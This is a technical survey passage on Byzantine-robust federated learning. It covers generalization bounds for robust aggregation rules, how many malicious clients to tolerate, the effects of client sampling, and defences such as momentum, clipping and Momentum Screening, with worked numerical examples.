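### Training error and error on new data

All these figures are for pictures or records that the models had not seen. Most of the theory in earlier sections is about the loss on the honest clients' own training data, $\mathcal{L}$, and not the expected loss on new data, $R$. On average over the random choice of training data, the excess loss on new data splits into two parts:

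$$R(w) - R^* \;\le\; \big[R(w) - \mathcal{L}(w)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}(w) - \mathcal{L}^*\big],$$

where the stars mark the lowest possible values. The second bracket is the training error that the theorems of Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues bound from below. The first is the generalization error, and it is positive when a model has fitted peculiarities of its training data that new data do not share.

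We can bound the generalization error using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one data point changes. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the models trained on two honest datasets that differ in a single point. Training is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of datasets and every example $z$, the expected loss of $w$ on $z$ exceeds that of $w'$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

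Stability limits the generalization error. Suppose we replace one training point with a fresh point from the same client's distribution and retrain the model. The original model's loss on the old point has the same expected value as the retrained model's loss on the fresh point, because both points come from the same distribution and each model was trained on the point in question. The generalization error is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on the fresh point, which is at most $\varepsilon$ by stability.

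With a plain average and no attackers, one data point out of $ns$ has little influence. Robust rules can make it far more influential.

### How one data point can reverse a model

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), the revised version of *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms*, studies this mainly for a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of $n - \hat f$ messages, SMEA finds the direction in which the messages vary most. It then averages the group for which that variance is smallest. When the model has a single parameter, this is simply the group with the lowest variance.

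A small version of the paper's construction has three clients with 100 data points each and a tolerance of one malicious client. Client 1's gradient is 0, client 2's is −1 and client 3's is 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, clients 1 and 3, and returns 0.495. Changing one of client 1's data points moves that client's gradient to −0.01. Client 1 is now closer to client 2, so SMEA returns −0.505, whereas a plain average would have changed by only 0.0033. If the losses are linear, these gradients stay constant, and the models trained with and without the changed data point move in opposite directions throughout training.

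In the paper, one of these three clients has poisoned its data. But a poisoned client still follows the training procedure, so an honest client with unusual data could send the same messages. The example therefore also works when all three clients are honest, and the instability then comes only from tolerating malicious clients.

The trimmed mean changes less here. With $\hat f = 1$, it returns 0 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. It doesn't switch between groups, so the earlier limit of $1/(n - 2\hat f)$ on one client's effect holds in every round. The lower bounds for SMEA therefore don't automatically apply to the trimmed mean.

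For convex losses whose gradients are never longer than $C$, and $T$ rounds with a small enough step size $\eta$, SMEA with $\hat f = f$ against clients that only poison their data satisfies

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\eta C^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)s}\right).$$

Against Byzantine clients, the corresponding bound for any robust rule is

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\eta C^2 T\left(\sqrt{\kappa} + \frac{1}{(n-f)s}\right).$$

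Here $\kappa$ compares the squared aggregation error with the largest variance in any one direction, not the total variance. With 15 clients, three of them malicious, and 100 data points per client, $f/(n-f)$ is 0.25. For SMEA, $\sqrt\kappa$ is on the order of the square root of that ratio, which is 0.5. The other term is 0.0008, and it is the only one that shrinks with more data per client.

These guarantees are weak in absolute terms. Two runs that average gradients of length at most $C$ can never differ in loss by more than $2\eta C^2 T$, and the first bound is still a quarter of this trivial limit. Both bounds also grow with every round. If the losses are strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\lambda$, both bounds stop growing, and the factor $2\eta C^2 T$ in the Byzantine bound becomes $2C^2/\lambda$.

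### Why Byzantine clients can do more harm than poisoned data

A Byzantine client can watch the other messages and change its behaviour in response. Suppose there are ten honest clients, five sending 1 and five sending −1, and five attackers who all send 2. SMEA averages the ten messages with the lowest variance. The ten honest messages have a variance of 1, but the attackers' messages and the five honest 1s have a variance of only 0.25. SMEA therefore returns 1.5, although the honest average is 0.

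If a single honest data point changes, the attackers see a slightly different message and respond by sending an enormous number instead. SMEA discards their messages and returns roughly 0. That one data point therefore determines whether the model moves by 1.5 steps in every round or hardly at all. Clients that poison their data once, before training starts, cannot react in this way.

The effect of the malicious clients on stability, for convex losses and leaving out constants and the factor $\eta C^2 T$, depends on their share as follows:

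| Malicious share $f/n$ | Byzantine clients | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | at most $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ | $f/(n-f)$ |
| From one third to a fixed margin below one half | $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ | $f/(n-f)$ |
| Close to one half | at least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | $f/(n-f)$ |

From one third upwards, the paper turns the gap in stability into a gap in generalization error. It constructs data, with one point per client, for which the generalization error equals the stability divided by $4(n-f)$. On these data, some Byzantine attack causes a generalization error that exceeds that of any poisoning attack by a factor of order

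$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}.$$

This is 2 when a third of the clients are malicious and about 7 when 49 of 99 are. The error on new data is the stability figure divided by $4(n-f)$, so with ten honest clients it is only a fortieth of that figure. The theorem therefore does more to show that the two kinds of attacker differ than to show that the loss is large.

No one has proved a gap of this kind when less than a third of clients are malicious. The paper's experiment covers that range, using 15 clients with one data point each, one to seven malicious clients, and five passes of training. Under poisoning, the measured generalization error closely matched the upper bound. Under a tailored Byzantine attack, it was higher at every number of attackers. It remains open whether the gap below a third is only a constant factor. The experiment also uses the artificial data and linear loss from the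 proof, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real training comes near the worst case.

Guarantees for training error are similar for both kinds of attacker, because they depend only on how accurately the server estimates the direction of descent in each round. Earlier analyses that found both kinds about equally harmful on new data, such as those by Yin and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, assumed that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the new analysis gives only upper bounds. The bounds for the two kinds of attacker differ in the same way, but a fractional power makes the difference smaller.

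*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that when clients add a little noise to their messages for privacy, adding more raises the generalization error, but when they already add a lot, adding more lowers it. The error probably falls because a model driven mostly by noise depends little on any one data point. Such a model can still be useless, with about equally high loss on training data and new data. In Nayak's simulation, clipping updates and adding noise cut the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack from 76.7% to 65.1%.

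### How well theory and experiment agree

For a fixed number of attackers, the theory of Chen and colleagues bounds the worst-case training error by a multiple of $\hat f G^2/(n - f - \hat f)$. Their results agree with the theory on the main points. Accuracy generally falls as $\hat f$ rises above $f$, falls much further when clients' data differ more, and collapses when $\hat f$ is below $f$.

The shape of the decline in accuracy matches the factor $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ less well. With 16 clients and no attackers, the factor at a tolerance of two is 18% of its value at seven, but when the clients' data were very different, 57% of the drop in accuracy at seven had already occurred at two. The square root of the factor, which describes the aggregation error itself, is still only 43% of its value at seven. An exact match was unlikely because accuracy does not change in proportion to the loss,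 and real data are not the worst case.

When clients hold similar data, the experiment is a fairly good test of the bound of Yin and colleagues. That bound contains the factor $1/\epsilon$ and, ignoring constants, grows more than fivefold between $\hat f = 4$ and $\hat f = 7$. Accuracy barely changed over that range, which supports the view that the bound's steep rise near one half comes from the proof and not from the trimmed mean itself.

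The stability theory has had no comparable test on real data. Test accuracy combines both parts of the split above, so a fall in accuracy could come from worse training, worse generalization, or both. Separating the two would require the training loss of the same models. Measuring stability directly would require retraining with one data point replaced, at several tolerance levels, against attackers who react to the change.

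## How many malicious clients should a system be set to tolerate?

An operator has to choose the tolerance $\hat f$ without knowing the number of attackers $f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, training can fail completely. If it is too high, training still works, but the server discards more honest values than it needs to in every round. Discarding them increases prediction error much more when honest clients' data differ, so the best tolerance depends on those data as well as on the odds of an attack.

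### Weighing the two mistakes

The CIFAR-10 accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured with 16 clients are enough for a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that four clients are attackers and a 90% chance that none are, and the operator must choose between no tolerance and a tolerance of four. With very different data, no tolerance gives an expected accuracy of $0.9 \times 65.6 + 0.1 \times 10.0 = 60.0\%$. The other cases work the same way:

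| Clients' data | Expected accuracy, no tolerance | Expected accuracy, tolerance of four | Chance of attack at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 60.0% | 49.1% | 28% |
| Moderately different | 71.9% | 76.5% | 3% |
| Similar | 73.2% | 77.7% | 3% |

When clients have similar data, tolerating four malicious clients is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 3%. When their data is very different, the chance has to be above 28%, because tolerating four adds 17 points to the prediction error when nobody attacks.

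These thresholds treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but attackers may be more likely to target a system they know has no defence. On the other hand, an operator will notice a model that does no better than guessing and can retrain it with a higher tolerance, so the failure wastes one training run. Attacks that lower accuracy by only a few points are harder to catch, because the operator has no attack-free model to compare with. The accuracy lost to tolerance is hard to notice for the same reason.

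The number of attackers is rarely all or nothing. Suppose that among 16 clients there are no attackers with probability 90%, one with 6%, two with 3% and four with 1%. If the tolerance is high enough, let the cost be the minimum worst-case loss from the earlier theorem, $\hat f G^2 / (2\mu(n-f-\hat f))$. If it is too low, let the cost be a fixed amount $F$. The tolerance with the lowest expected cost then depends on how large $G^2/2\mu$ is compared with $F$:

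| $G^2/2\mu$ as a share of $F$ | Best tolerance | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 4 | 0 |
| 5% to 38% | 2 | 1% |
| 38% to 93% | 1 | 4% |
| Above 93% | 0 | 10% |

As the heterogeneity $G^2$ rises, the operator should accept a larger risk of failure in exchange for discarding less honest information.

### When each round draws only some clients

In large systems, the server draws only $n$ clients for each round from a population in which a fraction $\alpha$ is Byzantine. Even if $\alpha$ is low, an unlucky draw can contain many attackers, so the tolerated fraction has to exceed $\alpha$.

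Suppose the server draws 20 clients at random from a large population that is 10% Byzantine. A round includes two attackers on average, but about 4% of rounds include five or more, and about 0.006% include nine or more. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, point out that small risks like these accumulate over rounds. If each round independently has probability $P$ of including more attackers than the system tolerates, the chance that at least one of $T$ rounds does is $1-(1-P)^T$.

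| Tolerance among 20 clients | Chance that a given round exceeds it | Chance that at least one of 1,000 rounds does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 4.3% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.24% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.042% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 6% |
| 9 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |

Protecting all 1,000 rounds therefore requires a tolerance of eight or nine, and nine is the highest that 20 clients allow. Without attackers, the trimmed mean's worst-case squared error is $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ times the honest variance, so raising the tolerance from two to eight increases the error from 0.11 to 0.67 times that variance.

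Maric and Abbas stress that a round with too many attackers doesn't always ruin the model. The outcome depends on what the attackers send and on the model's state at that point. But a Byzantine client can send values of any size, so one such round can ruin the model.

Drawing more clients helps, because the Byzantine share of a larger draw varies less. Its variance is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$. The following table gives the lowest tolerance that keeps the chance of a bad round at or below 1% over 1,000 rounds, again with a population that is 10% Byzantine:

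| Clients per round | Tolerance needed | As a share of the draw | Worst-case squared error without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 143 | 14% | 0.17 |

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general condition. With probability at least $p$, none of $T$ rounds contains more than $\hat f$ attackers if the server draws every client or if

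$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat f/n,\ \alpha)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\hat f/n$ must lie between $\alpha$ and one half. The function $D$ measures how far apart the tolerated share and the population share are. The closer they are, the more clients the server has to draw. The number of rounds enters through a logarithm, so longer training requires drawing only slightly more clients.

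The condition also implies a minimum number of clients to draw each round, below which even the maximum tolerance is not guaranteed to be enough. For 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, and 99% certainty, Allouah and colleagues obtain a draw of 26 clients with a tolerance of 11 for 500 rounds, and a draw of 29 with a tolerance of 13 for 1,500 rounds.

These tolerances are higher than necessary, because the formula only gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad draw. Maric and Abbas give the exact probability, which accounts for the fact that the server can't draw the same client twice in a round. By that calculation, tolerances of 9 and 10 are enough for the same draws and the same certainty. For 500 rounds, lowering the tolerance from 11 to 9 cuts the worst-case squared error without attackers from 0.73 to 0.53 times the honest variance.

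Beyond a certain size, a larger draw no longer improves the order of the error. Allouah and colleagues calculate that if 20% of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, drawing about a fifth of all clients in each of 500 rounds is enough to reach the best possible order. The constant factor in the error still matters, though. With a draw of this size, the system has to tolerate about a third of the drawn clients being Byzantine, well above the population's 20%.

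They also tested how few clients the server can draw per round, using FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. With 30 Byzantine clients among 150 and the tolerance at its maximum, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients. Their formula gives 57 as the smallest safe draw, so a somewhat smaller draw can work in practice against known attacks.

### Attackers who turn up more often

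All these figures assume that honest and Byzantine clients are equally likely to take part. Phones usually train only when they are idle and charging, while an attacker can keep its devices available all the time. If attackers are available with probability $p_B$ and honest clients with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas put the expected Byzantine share of a round at about

$$\frac{\alpha\,p_B}{\alpha\,p_B + (1-\alpha)\,p_H}.$$

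If $\alpha = 10\%$, attackers are always available, and honest clients are available a fifth of the time, then attackers make up 36% of available clients. In a draw of 20, ten or more clients would be attackers in over a tenth of rounds, and no tolerance would be high enough in those rounds.

The number of clients that respond can also vary. A server that trims eight values from each end of 20 has nothing left to average if only 16 clients respond. Trimming a fixed 40% from each end avoids this but protects less well in small rounds. If 10% of the population is Byzantine, attackers exceed the 40% limit 27 times as often in rounds of ten clients as in rounds of 20. Maric and Abbas recommend adjusting the trimming to the size of the round and postponing the update when too few clients respond. They also suggest limiting the influence of clients that take part unusually often.

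### Which shares are realistic

The cost of protection depends heavily on the share of attackers that the operator plans for. With 50 clients per round and at most a 1% chance of a bad round in 1,000, the required tolerances are:

| Byzantine share of the population | Tolerance among 50 clients | Worst-case squared error without attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.14 |
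| 10% | 16 | 0.47 |

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that production systems belong near the top of this table. Earlier papers on attacks and defences commonly assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker has to buy and modify devices, at about \$25 each, or break into other people's and avoid detection. At that price, even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost \$2.5 million. Anyone able to control so many phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

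Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for at most about 0.01% of clients to be malicious when attackers control the updates, and 0.1% when they only falsify data. At these percentages, attacks on the trimmed mean, MultiKrum and a rule that shortens long updates lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point on three datasets.

They also found that the plain average still learned well, because many rounds contained no attacker. But they scored each training run by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point, so a model that an attacker ruined later could still score well. Their experiments also drew only 25 to 50 clients per round, while production systems may draw up to 5,000. A single attacker is enough to ruin a plain average, and if 0.01% of clients were Byzantine, about two in five rounds of 5,000 clients would include at least one.

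The evidence favors a low tolerance over zero tolerance. In a draw of 5,000 clients, tolerating six malicious clients would protect 1,000 rounds with a failure chance of about 0.1%. With that setting and no attackers, the worst-case squared error would be only about 0.001 times the variance among honest clients.

More recent work allows for larger shares of malicious clients. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider 1% to 10% realistic, with clients drawn at random. They found that attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset under these and other practical conditions. In one of their examples, the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, and an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four of them in a round.

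An attacker may not need that many clients, because a few rounds in which many of them happen to be drawn can be enough. If it controlled ten of the 100 clients, four or more of them would be drawn in about eight of every 1,000 rounds.

The same paper lists nine industry platforms for federated learning, only two of which offer a robust rule such as Krum. This shows that most developers have not made robustness a priority, but not how many attackers their systems face. The proposed shares are also judgements about what attackers can afford, based partly on surveys and discussions among experts, rather than counts of attackers found in working systems.

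### Few clients, fake accounts and shared faults

Added prediction error is a weaker reason to set a low tolerance in small systems. If four companies train a model together, one malicious company is 25% of the clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) studies a system of this size, with four to six clients. With four clients, trimming one value from each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. One is therefore the only possible tolerance above zero, and the operator can only choose whether to have any protection. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover one attacker among four clients, or two among six.

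Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that companies are unlikely to send false updates because they are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but contracts don't prevent honest mistakes. For an operator with four clients whose data differ greatly, the choice may depend on whether contracts and professional maintenance make a failure less likely than the break-even chance.

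Fake clients are a more serious problem for the low estimates. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes attackers who take over real devices from those who register fake ones. Studies of compromised devices assume that less than 1% of clients are malicious, while studies of fake clients assume more than 10%. One machine can imitate many phones using free software, so a fake client costs far less than a real phone.

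Which estimate applies depends on how hard the system is to join. Mozaffari and colleagues expect large services such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri to keep fake clients out, but consider apps built on third-party code vulnerable. Social networks with many fake accounts could face the same problem. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider has already solved this problem, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before using federated learning.

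An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. Mozaffari and colleagues describe one who takes over a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the updates of many fake clients more effective.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a countermeasure that limits how many new clients can join in each round. This slows down an attacker who registers thousands of accounts at once. But an attacker can still register them gradually, so the countermeasure doesn't cap the total number of malicious clients.

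Software faults can also produce bad updates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server trying to detect bad updates can't distinguish a deliberate attack from an arbitrary system failure. If a faulty app update breaks training on a phone model that 15% of clients use, the share of bad clients can go from zero to 15% overnight. The cost of buying phones is irrelevant to this risk. Clients with the same fault may also be available at the same times of day, in which case calculations that assume random draws understate the risk. But faulty clients aren't trying to avoid detection, so simple checks may catch them before the server has to trim anything.

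### Why a median is not free

The median behaves as if the tolerance were always at its maximum, even though it has no $\hat f$ to set. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with 16 clients and no attackers, it would therefore have lowered accuracy by 22 points when the clients' data were very different and by 2.4 points when the data were similar.

The median's disadvantage grows with the number of clients if the number of attackers stays small. With 1,000 clients and no attackers, the median's worst-case squared error is almost equal to the honest variance, while that of a trimmed mean set to tolerate ten attackers is 0.01 times the honest variance.

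Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The trimmed mean, set for the expected number of attackers, matched the plain average at 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2%.

A median makes the most sense when clients hold similar data and the operator has little idea how many attackers to expect. It also adds no further prediction error when so few clients are drawn that the operator must set the tolerance to its maximum anyway, such as nine malicious clients out of 20.

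### Estimating the number of attackers during training

The server could instead estimate the number of attackers from the messages it receives. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this for a system that attaches error margins to predictions. Each client sends a summary of its data, and the server looks for the number of honest clients that makes the honest summaries most likely and the malicious ones least likely.

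Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, estimate the number of malicious clients for Krum in every round. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances from that client's update to all the others. It then finds where the distances jump by splitting the list in two so that the distances within each part vary as little as possible. It counts the clients beyond the jump as attackers.

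An attacker can mislead this method by having one client send an extreme update. Suppose six distances are 1, two are 10 and one is 1,000. The best split separates the 1,000 from everything else, so the server counts one attacker instead of three and treats the two clients at 10 as honest. Yang and Imam found that extreme updates made their earlier method underestimate the number of attackers. Their new version, ArKrum, first removes any distance that is further above the median than the smallest distance is below it.

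This remedy assumes that at least half the clients are honest. Even then, a malicious client's update can be the median if it stays close to the honest updates, contrary to Yang and Imam's argument that the median must come from an honest client.

In tests on handwritten digits and tweets with 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, ArKrum was in most cases about as accurate as Krum and MultiKrum, which must be given the number of attackers in advance. But 48 is the most that Krum can tolerate among 100 clients, so the server had little to gain from a lower estimate. A test with few or no attackers would show better whether estimating their number recovers the accuracy that a high fixed tolerance loses.

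Attackers can also push the estimate up by sending updates close to those of one group of honest clients. The remaining honest clients then look more like outliers, and the server may exclude them. When the server bases its estimate on earlier rounds, attackers can behave honestly until the estimate falls and then all attack at once.

Even without such tricks, the server may not be able to infer the number of attackers from the messages, because honest clients with unusual data can cause the same jump. An estimator followed by a trimmed mean is still an aggregation rule, so the lower bound $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$ applies, with $\hat f$ as the largest number of attackers that the combination can withstand. Estimation can reduce the added error in ordinary rounds, when honest updates are close together and the attackers stand out, but it can't improve the worst case.

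## What allows more malicious clients to be tolerated at a lower cost?

The lower bound $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$ applies to a server that sees only the clients' messages, does not know how far apart honest ones should be, and must settle on a single answer. A server with something more to work with can reduce the prediction error, tolerate more malicious clients, or both. Each addition has its own price:

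| Extra resource | Error added by tolerance when nobody attacks | Share of attackers tolerated | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past rounds | Mainly the part due to different data | Below one half | More rounds, and clients that keep coming back |
| A known limit on honest differences | None, if the limit is right | Below one half | Someone has to find the limit |
| Repeated computation | None, with enough copies | Below one half | Several times the work, and shared data |
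| Trusted data at the server | Depends on how well the data represent the clients | Can exceed one half | Collecting the data |
| Several candidate models | Noise from using one client at a time | Can exceed one half | Slow training, and no single final model |

### Memory of past rounds

An attacker can hide a small shift inside the random noise of honest messages. No single round gives it away, but if the shift points the same way every time, the damage adds up. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, defend against this with momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each client sends a running average $v_i$, which it updates in every round:

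$$v_i \leftarrow (1-\theta)\,v_i + \theta\, g_i.$$

With $\theta = 0.1$, the running average mainly reflects the last ten or so rounds. Averaging reduces the variance of independent batch noise to $\theta/(2-\theta)$ of its original value, or about 5%, but doesn't cancel a constant shift. If an attacker shifts its message by one standard deviation of the honest noise, the shift is hard to spot among raw gradients, but it is 4.4 standard deviations of the noise in the running averages.

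Momentum doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between clients' data. An honest client with unusual data deviates from the other clients as consistently as the attacker does, so averaging its messages over rounds doesn't bring them any closer to the others.

Variance reduction can remove the batch noise altogether. In one version, each client stores the last gradient it computed for each of its data points. It then picks a point at random and sends the point's new gradient, minus the stored one, plus the average of all its stored gradients. As the model settles, the new and stored gradients become nearly equal and the noise disappears. The client needs enough memory to store one gradient per data point. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) combines this method with the geometric median. Its analysis shows a smaller final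 error than with ordinary robust training, because the variation within each client's data matters much less.

Variance reduction does not remove the differences between clients. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022), the lowest error that a related method can reach is still proportional to $G^2$, and Allouah and colleagues also describe variance reduction as not very helpful when clients' data differ.

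Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, prove matching limits for methods that pass noisy gradients through a robust rule. The guaranteed gradient norm can't fall below order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$ however long training lasts. The rest of the error can become as small as the operator likes, but for non-convex losses, getting it down to a small $\epsilon$ takes a number of gradients per client of at least order

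$$\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-\hat f)\,\epsilon^4}.$$

The formula depends on how many attackers the system is set to tolerate, not on how many are present. With 100 clients and a tolerance of ten attackers, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 0.125, which makes the first term about 11 times the second. Memory replaces the error from batch noise with a longer training run.

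Shi and colleagues also give methods that reach these limits up to logarithmic factors. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out a mistake in the original analysis of the accelerated method. That analysis holds only if the loss is not much steeper in some directions than in others.

Memory of past gradients is useful only if the server can tell which client sent each one. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If a different set could be Byzantine in every round, their lower bound of order $\alpha\sigma^2$ would apply to every algorithm. Clients also have to take part often, because a phone that trains once in a thousand rounds has no recent gradients to average.

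Averaging across clients can reduce the differences that remain even with memory. In *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020), the server applies its robust rule to averages of $k$ randomly chosen messages, and may use each message up to $k$ times. One attacker can then contaminate $k$ averages, so the method works only if attackers make up less than $1/(2k)$ of clients. With 100 clients, averaging with $k=2$ lowers the limit from 49 attackers to 24.

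Whether this is a good trade depends on $\alpha$. If averaging in pairs halves the honest variance and doubles the share of contaminated inputs, the earlier bound on the geometric median's squared error falls from 4.5 to 2.5 times the original variance with 5% attackers, but rises from 7 to 18 times with 20%.

### A known limit on honest differences

If the server knows that no honest message is longer than $\rho$, it can shorten every longer message to length $\rho$ and then take the plain average. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this simple defence. An attacker's shortened message is at most $2\rho$ from the honest average, and attackers send a fraction $\alpha$ of the messages, so the error is at most $2\alpha\rho$. The server does not have to set $\hat f$, and the error is zero when there are no attackers.

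Their practical version, centered clipping, measures each message's distance from the previous round's result and keeps part of every message. They compared it with other rules on MNIST without any attackers, using 16 clients that each processed one image at a time. Each digit was half as common as the one before. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of images in the two most common classes. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited in this way.

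*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) presents Momentum Screening, which uses a known limit to decide which messages to exclude. Clients send momentum, and the server keeps each message that has at least half of all messages, including itself, within a distance $\tau$. The server then averages the messages it kept.

To prove the guarantee, suppose that fewer than half the clients are Byzantine and that any two honest messages are at most $\tau$ apart. Every honest message then passes the test. An attacker's message passes only if at least half of all messages lie within $\tau$ of it, and at least one of those must be honest. That honest message is within $\tau$ of every other honest message, so the attacker's message is within $2\tau$ of them all and of their average. Attackers send at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the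 kept messages, so the squared error is at most $4\alpha^2\tau^2$.

### Does screening escape the lower bound?

Suppose twelve clients send 0 and four send 1. Any rule that tolerates four attackers has to return 0, even if all sixteen clients are honest and their average is 0.25. Momentum Screening with $\tau = 1$ keeps every client and returns 0.25, so it does not tolerate four attackers.

If the four are attackers, Momentum Screening still returns 0.25, while the trimmed mean correctly returns 0. The attackers shift the result even though the honest clients agree perfectly, so no finite $\kappa$ can describe the method. By the strict definition of tolerance, it doesn't tolerate even one attacker. Its guarantee is different: the error is small compared with $\tau$, rather than compared with the actual spread of honest messages. This works only because the server knows the limit in advance.

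The advantage lasts through training. In the earlier example, twelve honest clients have the loss $w^2$ and four have $(w+1)^2$. The two groups' gradients differ by 2 at every $w$, so a server with $\tau = 2$ averages all sixteen and reaches the true optimum at $w = -\tfrac14$. A rule that tolerates four attackers settles at $w=0$, where the loss is a third higher.

Let $\zeta$ bound the distance between any honest client's gradient and the average of the honest clients' gradients. Murata and colleagues prove that the squared gradient left after a long run is of order $\alpha^2\zeta^2$, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better order for losses with this bound. Earlier methods reached order $\alpha G^2$, which is the best possible for losses with a given $G^2$.

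The two results are compatible. In the old worst case, a share $\alpha$ of the honest clients differs from the rest by some distance $D$. When $\alpha$ is small, $G^2$ is about $\alpha D^2$ and $\zeta$ is about $D$, so both formulas give about $\alpha^2D^2$. Ignoring constants, Momentum Screening has the better guarantee when $\alpha$ is below $(G/\zeta)^2$.

Murata and colleagues found that $\zeta$ was roughly one to three times $G$ for several neural networks, including on a realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of three, Momentum Screening has the better guarantee when up to 11% of clients are malicious. If 19 of 20 clients were identical and one differed, the ratio would be 4.4 and the threshold would fall to 5%.

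### Setting the limit wrongly

If no clients attack, setting $\tau$ too high does no harm, because the server averages all clients. Under attack, doubling $\tau$ quadruples the bound on the squared error.

Setting $\tau$ too low brings back the prediction error that comes with tolerating more malicious clients. With $\tau = 0.5$, the server in the example drops the four clients that send 1, even if they are honest. A low $\tau$ can also let attackers decide which honest clients the server keeps. Suppose seven honest clients send 0, five honest clients send 1, and there are four attackers. The honest clients' average is 0.42.

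With $\tau = 1$, the attackers do the most damage by sending 2. The server keeps all the messages and returns 0.81, an error of 0.40. With $\tau = 0.5$, the attackers can send 1.5 instead. The five honest clients at 1 then have nine messages within 0.5 of their own value, counting their own, and pass the test. The seven honest clients at 0 have only their own seven messages, one short of half. The server drops this larger honest group and returns 1.22, so the error doubles to 0.81.

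An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a large $\tau$, particularly if attacks are unlikely. Murata and colleagues chose the long-run value of $\tau$ separately for each model and dataset, but did not change it with the number of attackers. Finding a good value is harder without an attack-free run for comparison.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine. Half of the training data was spread evenly over the honest clients and the other half was sorted by class. All the methods used momentum, and the two medians and Krum also averaged messages in pairs first. The best test accuracies that a large image network reached during training were:

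| Rule | Lowest accuracy under four other attacks | "A little is enough" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.3% | 19.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.9% | 19.1% |
| Geometric median | 81.5% | 20.3% |
| Krum | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Centered clipping | 64.2% | 22.7% |
| Momentum Screening | 83.5% | 83.3% |

The plain average withstood four of the five attacks, so those four are a weak test of a defence. Under the fifth, Momentum Screening was about a point worse than the plain average had been under the milder attacks, while most of the other rules collapsed.

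In a second test, Murata and colleagues varied the share of attackers from 5% to 45%. Momentum Screening stayed closer than centered clipping to the accuracy of averaging without an attack, especially when attackers were few, as expected from the factor of $\alpha^2$.

The method also requires clients to send a message after every step. Taking several local steps per round would reduce communication, but it could push honest clients further apart and so require a larger $\tau$.

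### Repeated computation

If several clients compute the gradient of the same data, the server can compare their results directly, because honest clients that follow the same instructions return exactly the same vector, however unusual the data are.

If the server gives each piece of data to $2f+1$ clients and at most $f$ of them are Byzantine, at least $f+1$ of the answers are correct and identical. At most $f$ are false, so the most common answer is correct. With only $2f$ clients, $f$ attackers could agree on a false answer and force a tie.

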